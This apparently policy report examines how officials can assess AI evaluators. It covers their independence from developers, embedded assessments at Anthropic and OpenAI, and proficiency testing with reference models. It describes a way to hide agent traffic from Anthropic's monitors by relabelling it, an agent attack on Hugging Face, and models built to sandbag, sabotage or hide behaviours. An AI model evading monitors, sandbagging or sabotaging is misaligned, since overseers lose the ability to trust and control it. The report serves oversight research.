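OpenAI gave METR computing credits. That doesn't mean METR was lenient about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, but it shows that even a separate nonprofit can depend on a developer for resources it needs. An official will therefore learn more by finding out which parts of the evaluation the developer controlled than by asking whether the evaluator is "independent."

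*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgement and report its findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests itself, and keep doing so over time. An evaluator may meet one condition and fail another. For example, it may be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on access that the developer could withdraw next month.

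### What an official can check

An official can start by asking who chose the evaluator. A developer that chooses its own can replace an evaluator that found too many problems with a more lenient one, so the official should ask which others the developer approached and whether it has stopped working with any. The EU's Code of Practice already requires the developer to explain its choice in its Model Report.

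The official also needs to know what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, and whether any of the fee depends on the result or on meeting a launch date. Free computing and free access to models count as payment too. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

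The developer usually decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, whether the safeguards are on, and how many days the evaluator has before release. The developer can use these decisions to weaken a test without editing the report. The official should ask for the dates when access began and ended, and a list of the evaluator's requests that the developer refused.

The official should read the contract's publication clause closely. A developer that may remove only defined kinds of information, such as security details, has far less power over the report than one that may remove anything not already public. The official should also find out how long the developer can delay the report, and whether the evaluator may say that a cut affected its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exit clause that would let a developer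 block publication of the findings altogether. Such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but the published reports would then tend to be favourable.

Staff may also soften a report because they hope to work for the developer, which wants people with their skills. An official can ask where staff who recently left the evaluator went and whether they had to wait before joining a company they had tested. The official should also ask who can end the contract and what happens to unfinished findings if they do, because an evaluator that the developer can dismiss at any time may hold back criticism to keep the contract.

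Pressure of this kind works like an extra miss rate. If a tester misses a share m of dangerous models, and softens a share s of its "above threshold" findings into "below threshold" ones, the share of dangerous models it reports as safe is:

m + (1 − m)s

A tester with a 20% miss rate who softens one finding in four therefore clears 40% of dangerous models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would rise from 2.3% to about 4.4%. A second evaluator that depended on the same developer would help less than usual, because it might soften the same findings.

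### When an in-house team can qualify

A developer's own testers do badly on nearly all these questions, since the developer hires, pays and can dismiss them. But other industries accept some in-house work if the testers are separate enough from the people whose work they judge. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, defines three types.

A Type A body for bicycle helmets would be an outside firm that has no part in designing, making, selling or using the helmets it inspects. A Type B body would be a department of a helmet company that inspects only for that company. It must be an identifiable unit with its own reporting line, and its inspectors can't also design or make the helmets. A Type C body may belong to a helmet maker and may also inspect for outside customers, but normally the same person can't make and inspect the same item. Accreditors can recognise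 all three types of body, and none of these bodies may pay inspectors in a way that influences their results.

Under Directive 2014/68/EU, EU member states can authorise a company's own inspectorate to assess pressure equipment, such as industrial boilers and pipes, that will be used on the company's sites. This is sensible partly because the company would suffer if the equipment exploded. An AI developer would bear much less of the harm if a criminal used its model to attack a hospital, so its testers would need stronger protection from the rest of the company.

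To resemble a Type B body, a developer's evaluation team would need a head who reports to the board or a safety committee instead of the executive in charge of launches. Its members would not be allowed to train the model or build its safeguards. The team would control its own computing budget and decide when elicitation had gone far enough. It would also save its conclusions before management commented on them, and a relying authority could ask to see that version. Keeping pay independent of the release would be harder, because many employees of AI developers hold shares whose value may depend on its success.

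Elicitation also makes independence harder, because the people who trained a model often know best how to get it to perform. If they help with the test, the team is closer to Type C, and someone else should do the scoring and decide when to stop testing.

The three types are meant for inspectors, not testing laboratories, but they are a useful guide because deciding whether a model has met a threshold written in words takes judgement similar to an inspector's. Even a well-separated team gives little protection against leaders determined to mislead the public, because those leaders can close it down.

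### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements affect results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what would happen if plants no longer controlled who audited them or how the auditors were paid.

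In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of the plants into a reformed system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated some of the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. The auditors knew about these repeat visits, called back-checks. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings also earned more.

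The researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particle emissions, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, they missed at least 52 of every 59 violations, or 88%.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the pollution readings they reported were 50 to 70% higher. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it.

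The plants responded by polluting less. When the researchers measured emissions at the end, plants in the reformed system emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment could not show how much each change contributed. An authority that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller benefit.

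### What carries over to AI

Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would be fairly easy, and the clearinghouse proposals already include this. Assigning them at random would be harder. If only three teams can do a particular test, and one already works for the developer and another is busy, only one is left. But an authority could still choose the evaluator, or let the developer reject one candidate and have no say over the rest. This would stop developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with more work. The shortage of evaluators may also help a little, because an evaluator that is hard to replace has less to lose by reporting bad results.

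The secrecy of AI systems is a bigger obstacle. A Gujarat auditor who lost one client could audit another plant, but an evaluator that loses OpenAI's cooperation can't study its unreleased models anywhere else. Even a nonprofit that takes no fees therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A central fund would leave that reason in place, and removing it would take a legal right of access, like the Commission's under Article 92, or a contract that stops the developer from cutting off access before the work is finished.

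Back-checks are probably the part most worth copying. After the reports were submitted, an authority could select one evaluation in five at random and have a government AI institute rerun some of the tasks on the same version of the model. The first evaluator would have to keep its full logs, and the developer would have to preserve that version. Back-checks would be less conclusive in AI than in Gujarat, where a second measurement came close to the true level of pollution, because both AI teams could miss the same capability. They would still expose an evaluator that had left out its own bad results.

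Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms whose clients wanted a passing result, while many people at METR or Apollo Research took the job because they worry about AI, so the auditors' 88% miss rate shouldn't be assumed to apply to AI evaluators. The figure is more useful as a warning of what can happen when a large market of ordinary contractors forms to carry out a compulsory audit, as may happen in Illinois from 2028.

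### The embedded assessments of 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. This reduces the developer's control over what the evaluators learn, because they can compare what managers tell them with what they see. It may also make them more dependent on the developer.

METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One weakness METR found, described by Charnock and colleagues, was that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from them. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another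 problem had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

The pilot's reporting terms were much more restrictive. According to METR (2026), the 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff saw it, in redacted form. METR published more detail in May. In METR's public account, Charnock and colleagues also found no sign of a formal route for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix.

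| Assessment | Evaluators and duration | Subject | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Full report to Anthropic; more findings published in May |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the July incident | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
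| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays; Apollo may explain its limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

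Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting developers remove security details, legally privileged material, commercial secrets and other parties' confidential information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

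Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these terms. The others, including SecureBio and the large consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. An official who wants to rely on SecureBio's biological tests needs to see SecureBio's agreement, not METR's. For Accenture, the official should ask what other business it does with Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. But the access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance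 approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

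### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own minimum

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for further conditions on embedded assessments. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

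The March pilot gave METR deep access to a small part of Anthropic's systems, but one person had only three weeks to use it, and METR didn't publish the detailed findings until May. Anthropic's October terms come closest to the Forum's conditions, provided the company keeps its redactions narrow. OpenAI's agreements are harder to judge. Apollo Research and Transluce have enough time for a defined set of questions, but they and OpenAI agree on the scope together, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

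According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This concession is valuable because a relying authority should be able to learn from Apollo if the access turns out to be too narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out in advance what Transluce plans to assess and the conditions its staff will work under.

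A METR report published in November shows both the strength and the weakness of a right to publish with redactions. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also saw the private version, where the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that criticism.

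Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. On 27 November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in the report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted version because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Even if METR is completely honest, the committee has to trust that METR did the analysis properly.

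An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to take METR's word for this, but the claim is definite enough that someone with access to the full text could later prove it wrong.

Most of these assessments examine how developers monitor their agents or test their alignment, so they provide little direct evidence of whether a model can help with a cyber-attack. An embedded team could still be very useful to an authority that wants to rely on a developer's capability tests, for example by reading the original logs to check whether the developer stopped a test early or left out an embarrassing run.

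### The danger of getting too close

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may come to think like them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

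METR published the 1.97 figure two months later, which counts against the idea that it can't criticise Anthropic. There could still be subtler effects, such as trusting a friend's explanation and never running the test that would have contradicted it. The Gujarat experiment gives little guidance on this, because it changed how auditors were assigned and paid, not their social ties.

Bank examiners and auditors already have rules for the same problem. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar one-year bar on top financial jobs at a client. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period for embedded evaluators, covering both the developer they assessed and its competitors. Barring evaluators from joining the developer removes a reason to please it. The restriction on joining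 competitors mainly protects the developer's secrets.

Another suggestion is to rotate evaluators between reviews. New people are less likely to have friends on the developer's staff or to have accepted the developer's explanation for a strange result. However, they need months to learn the developer's systems, and there may be nobody to replace the evaluators who leave. If METR rotated its six-person team every year, it would need six more people with the same skills, and cooling-off rules would make them harder to recruit.

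Where rotation isn't practical, Charnock et al. propose that staff who are not embedded periodically review the findings. This is cheaper and probably the best option for a small evaluator, but the contract has to allow it. Under the March arrangement, only some METR colleagues could have reviewed the findings, and only in redacted form.

None of these remedies addresses Gyges's point about revocable authority. METR's team is inside Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic has likened the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and the bank can't send them home. For an authority, this means that an embedded team's reports are most reliable while the relationship is good, and that a sudden end to the arrangement should itself count as a warning.

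### When the evaluator is a government institute

Government institutes don't compete for developers' fees, but they answer to politicians. CAISSI, the US centre, shows how quickly the answers to the independence questions can change. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

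The Associated Press followed with its own report on 8 November, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, as one director had lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next had resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

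Critics quoted in the report fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The former officials spoke anonymously, and the report doesn't identify any finding that the White House has changed. That is too little evidence for an authority to discard CAISSI's past work. But a White House office now seems to have informal influence over the staff, and outsiders can't see whether it uses that influence to affect their results.

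A foreign authority has more reason to worry about this than an American one. The White House wants to keep the US ahead in AI, and CAISSI is supposed to defend American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. A mild verdict on an American model or a harsh one on a Chinese model would serve both aims. Unlike Congress, the foreign authority also can't question CAISSI's director in a hearing or demand its files. Yet if CAISSI's verdict on an American model was wrong, people in the authority's country could suffer a resulting attack.

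CAISI's silence about a model has also become harder to interpret. If an institute publishes all its results, the absence of a warning about a model it has tested is mildly reassuring. But when CAISI publishes nothing, a foreign authority can't tell whether it found no danger, found one and told only the US government, or never ran the test.

The authority can still accept a CAISI finding that a model is dangerous if another team can reproduce it. For a "below threshold" report on an American model, it should ask for the logs, the names of the people who approved the text, and a statement of whether anyone outside the technical team asked for changes. Joint testing is better protected against such interference. When CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 together in July, neither could easily have softened the result without the other noticing.

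The UK's AI Security Institute needs the same scrutiny. It is part of a government department whose ministers also want good relations with AI companies. White's letter to the Commons committee praised Anthropic's partnership with the UK government, including its work with the institute. Because testing in the UK is voluntary, a company that disliked the institute's findings could decline the next test.

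## Proficiency testing with models whose properties are known

An evaluator can be independent and still be bad at finding dangers. The most direct way to check its skill is to give it a model whose dangers somebody else already knows and see what it finds. Proficiency tests check accredited laboratories in a similar way.

### How a proficiency test works

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the FDA asked 14 veterinary laboratories to work out what was killing the calves in a fictional herd. The organisers took liver from healthy cattle, added lead at 16 micrograms per gram and blended it so that every laboratory would receive the same material. To check the blending, they measured three randomly chosen samples twice each. The results varied by only about 2%, and the organisers used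 their average, 16.35, as the assigned value, meaning the figure they treated as correct.

Each laboratory received some of the liver, an image of damaged brain tissue and a description of the herd, but nobody told it to look for lead. It had to name three possible causes, choose its own chemical tests and decide whether the amounts it found were dangerous. Thirteen laboratories correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The fourteenth ruled out lead because it had sent its sample to a subcontractor, which reported almost none. The organisers asked for an analysis of what had gone wrong.

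In most chemical proficiency tests, the laboratories know which substance to measure and can prepare their instruments for it. The calf test is a better guide for AI, because an AI evaluator also has to decide where to look. The organiser of an AI version would freeze one model, give every evaluator an identical copy and keep the answer secret. Each evaluator would report a result and its uncertainty by a fixed date, and any evaluator that failed would have to find out why. IAS accredits an organiser only if whoever measures the test items meets laboratory standards.

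### Scoring the results

The standard for the statistics is ISO 13528, and Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* explains its main scores. The simplest is the z score:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here x is the evaluator's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z score with an absolute value of 2 or less is satisfactory, 3 or more is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

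Another score, En, takes account of the uncertainty that the evaluator states:

En = (x − X)/√(Ux² + UX²)

Ux and UX are the expanded uncertainties (the 95% margins) of the evaluator's result and the assigned value. The result is satisfactory if En is between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 40% of attempts, so X is 0.40, and the organiser sets σ at 0.05. Evaluator A reports a success rate of 0.31. Its z score is (0.31 − 0.40)/0.05 = −1.8, which is a pass. Evaluator B reports 0.22, gets −3.6 and fails.

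Evaluator A also states an uncertainty of 0.08, and the uncertainty of the assigned value is 0.03. Its En is therefore:

−0.09/√(0.08² + 0.03²) ≈ −1.05

So A passes on z and fails on En. The z score compares A's error with the organiser's tolerance, while En compares it with the margin A claimed. A's result was accurate enough for the organiser, but its claimed margin was too narrow. A margin of 0.08 is about what chance variation alone would produce over 130 runs. If A accounted only for chance variation, it left out any error from poor elicitation.

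An evaluator could also pass on En by stating a very large uncertainty. If B stated an uncertainty of 0.20, its En would be about −0.89, a pass, even though it found barely half the true success rate. An organiser should therefore use both scores. ISO 13528 also has a section on checking whether participants' stated uncertainties are reasonable.

The choice of σ can matter as much as the formula. ISO (2022) lists five ways to set it, including expert judgement, experience from earlier rounds and the results of the current round. AI evaluators have no long series of earlier rounds to use. Using the current round is risky because widely differing results would make σ large and let poor results pass. It would be better to base σ on the decision that depends on the test. If an authority acts whenever a model's success rate is above 0.25, B's error would clear a dangerous model, while A's would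 do no harm.

The assigned value has its own uncertainty. Eurachem advises organisers to add it to the denominator of the z score when its standard uncertainty exceeds 0.3σ. In the example, the standard uncertainty is half the 0.03 margin, which is exactly 0.3σ, and the correction would move A's score only from −1.8 to −1.7. But establishing the assigned value this precisely would take more than 1,000 runs, so somebody would have to pay for a lot of computing before the first evaluator started.

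### What evaluators could be tested on

An open-weight model is the easiest test item to share because anyone can download it. Every evaluator has the same copy, and the developer can't change it halfway through the exercise. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes used Llama 3.1 405B in a joint exercise in late 2024, according to NIST.

However, nobody knows the full ability of such a model, so the assigned value is only the best result anyone has achieved so far. If a third evaluator in the example reported 0.55, it would get a z score of +3 and fail, even though it might be better at elicitation than the organiser. For an AI test, the organiser should treat a surprisingly high result as a sign that the assigned value may be too low, and raise that value if another team can reproduce the result.

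A reference model avoids this problem because someone has trained it to have a known property. Researchers often call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Some perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser uses the password to measure the model's full ability, and the evaluator has to bring out the same ability without the password. Dangerous-capability evaluators face a very similar task in practice.

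A badly made reference model can give a misleading measure of an evaluator's ability. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a good one must show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities and produce natural outputs. They compare two models that each showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one of them kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

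Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 models from an earlier collection, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from an unmodified model's. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, one tool for reading its internal state also got better at recovering the hidden rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an evaluator may sometimes fail because the test item is damaged. Training can also leave traces that make the hidden property too easy to find, so the organiser needs to check for both problems before sending the models out.

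### Blind auditing exercises

AI's closest equivalent to a proficiency test is the blind auditing exercise, in which people search a model for a property its makers have hidden. In an influential 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four human teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that the model proved useful for comparing auditing techniques.

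An AI agent has since solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. In Anthropic's tests on other models, an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a much larger set of reference models. Each of the 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many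 varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to audit than those that had learned from example conversations. An evaluator's miss rate therefore depends on the test models, so an official should ask which dangerous behaviours the rate covers and how the models acquired them.

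Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested something closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the exercise, in which a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers.

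The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

One encouraging result from the second phase was that training a sandbagger on a single correct example of a task always restored its full performance on that task. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. But a capability evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do, and can use this kind of training without determining whether the model was sandbagging.

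*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, easier exercise. It used five versions of Claude. Three were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it well, and two were harmless. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results. The researcher identified every model correctly within two hours.

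The agent would have done much worse alone, because it flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. The exercise is good evidence that the combined procedure can catch a blatant saboteur. But Anthropic both made the models and supplied the auditor, so a foreign authority would have more reason to trust the result if an outside organiser repeated the exercise.

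### How many reference models a miss rate needs

None of these exercises can give an official a precise miss rate for a particular evaluator. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models, including five from a trial game, and a single blue team are too few for quantitative estimates. Standard statistics show how many would be enough. If an evaluator finds the danger in all n of the dangerous reference models it examines, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

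1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger numbers this is roughly 3/n. The table also shows the range of plausible miss rates if the evaluator misses one model in five.

| Dangerous reference models | Highest plausible miss rate if it misses none | Plausible range if it misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4–62% |
| 10 | 26% | 6–51% |
| 20 | 14% | 8–42% |
| 60 | 5% | 12–32% |
| 250 | 1% | 15–25% |

In the earlier 100-to-1 case, the authority needed a miss rate of at most 8.5%. To demonstrate that rate, an evaluator would have to find the danger in 34 out of 34 models. In the 1,000-to-1 case, it would need 332 out of 332.

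This would take human teams a lot of time. The blue team in the sandbagging exercise spent 32 person-hours on each model in the first phase, and at that pace 34 models would take nearly 1,100 person-hours. Several evaluators could share the work by examining different models, but the result would then be an average for the group. One evaluator could instead examine all the models over several years, though its methods and staff would probably change in the meantime.

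A small test can still expose a bad evaluator. An evaluator that misses 60% of dangers has about a 1% chance of finding all five in a five-model test, compared with 77% for one that misses 5%. An authority could reasonably require a perfect score on five models before considering an evaluator, as long as it didn't treat a pass as proof of a low miss rate.

Repeated runs on the same reference models add less information than they seem to. With each set of tools, the AuditBench investigator made 896 runs, but they covered only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs on each. If m is the number of runs per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between results on the same behaviour, the number of independent runs they are worth is:

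n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 896 runs would provide only about as much information as 28 independent runs. An organiser with money for more testing should therefore usually plant new behaviours instead of repeating tests of old ones.

The organiser also needs harmless models, which AuditBench lacks, to measure false alarms. Adding them would double the work, but without them an evaluator could achieve a miss rate of zero by calling every model dangerous. If an evaluator wrongly flagged 3 of 60 harmless models, its false-alarm rate would plausibly lie between 2% and 14%.

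### Wrong answers, leaks and extra effort

Mistakes that evaluators share can also distort the scoring of a proficiency test. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyses a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. On the three difficult bullets, examiners wrongly reported a match 19.2% of the time, and about half of the answers were "inconclusive". The test company accepted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer.

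The same could happen in AI if nine out of ten evaluators used the same software and failed to get a model to break into a network. If the organiser took the majority's answer as correct, the one evaluator that succeeded would fail the test. The organiser can avoid this by planting a property in the model and basing the assigned value on that property instead of the participants' results, but this doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to plant.

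Some of the firearms examiners also assumed that at least one bullet had to match. AI evaluators could likewise assume that at least one model in a reference set must be dangerous, so the organiser should vary how many are, sometimes including none, and always keep the number secret.

Commercial pressure can also make tests too easy. Scurich and Albright quote the president of the firearms test company acknowledging pressure to make its tests easier. Evaluators that pay for their own proficiency tests would also have an interest in easy tests. An organiser with separate funding could include models of varying difficulty, from those that sabotage openly to those that hide an ability well.

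Reference models also become less useful for testing once their hidden properties are public. AuditBench, the sandbagging models and the replica of Marks and colleagues' model are all public. This helps practice and research, but an evaluator that has studied a model can recognise its hidden property, and an AI agent may have been trained on text about it. For scored tests, an organiser should keep fresh models private and retire them after use. Measuring a miss rate precisely would then be even more expensive, because the evaluator would need dozens of models it had never seen.

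Planted properties can differ from natural ones, and no method fully solves this problem. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that holds back for reasons of its own. Their sandbagging models could also be harder to detect than naturally occurring ones, because the red team trained them to fool evaluators. An organiser can train reference models in several ways to see whether an evaluator's results depend on the method. Even a very good score would leave some doubt about the evaluator's results on a new model that learned to hide its abilities by itself.

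Evaluators may also try harder when they know they are being tested. *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared results from up to 42 laboratories on the same blood, sent both as an announced test and disguised as ordinary patients' samples. The laboratories' results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. About 60% of the laboratories seemed to take special care with the announced samples, although most of the differences were too small to matter to a patient.

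EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a similar experiment with dust and paint. Twelve customers slipped test samples into their usual batches. The laboratories had all passed an announced round, but about 11% of their results on the disguised samples fell outside the range accepted in that round.

A laboratory can improve its proficiency test score by measuring the test sample several times and reporting the average, even if it measures ordinary samples only once. An AI evaluator could likewise use its best staff and 500 runs for a proficiency test, then give a paying customer ten runs. Its miss rate in the test would then be accurate only for a kind of evaluation it almost never does.

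Disguised tests are the obvious remedy. The US National Academy of Sciences recommended them for forensic laboratories in 2009, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. The Houston Forensic Science Center now mixes invented cases with real ones in six of its sections (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

This would be much harder with AI models. A developer would have to present a reference model to the evaluator as its next release, and might warn an evaluator it liked. The evaluator could also waste weeks of scarce staff time on a model that nobody planned to sell. A less wasteful option is to announce the test but hold the evaluator to the staff hours, computing budget and number of attempts in its ordinary contracts. The organiser can check the logs from both the test and the ordinary contracts to see whether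 the evaluator kept to those limits.

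## How far evaluators agree when they test the same model

A formal proficiency test would show how much AI evaluators' results differ and which evaluators are wrong. No such test exists yet for dangerous capabilities, so the best evidence comes from cases where several evaluators tested or graded the same ordinary model.

Laboratories distinguish two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely one tester's results agree when that tester repeats a test with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely different testers' results agree. For example, a laboratory that measures shocks of 284, 285 and 286 g on three identical helmets has good repeatability. If a second laboratory then measures 310 g on another identical helmet, reproducibility is poor, and the first laboratory could not have discovered this by repeating its own tests.

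### The three joint exercises

The international network of government institutes ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 to align the institutes' methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the main aim of the July exercise as improving testing methods, not ranking models. The exercises show where results diverged and often why, but they did not score the institutes.

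| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual benchmark | The US, UK and Singapore; only the US ran the multilingual benchmark |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, plus separate runs by Japan and Australia in one language each |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large | Hacking tasks | The UK |
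| July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages | Singapore, plus variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed open-weight models | Hacking tasks | The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |

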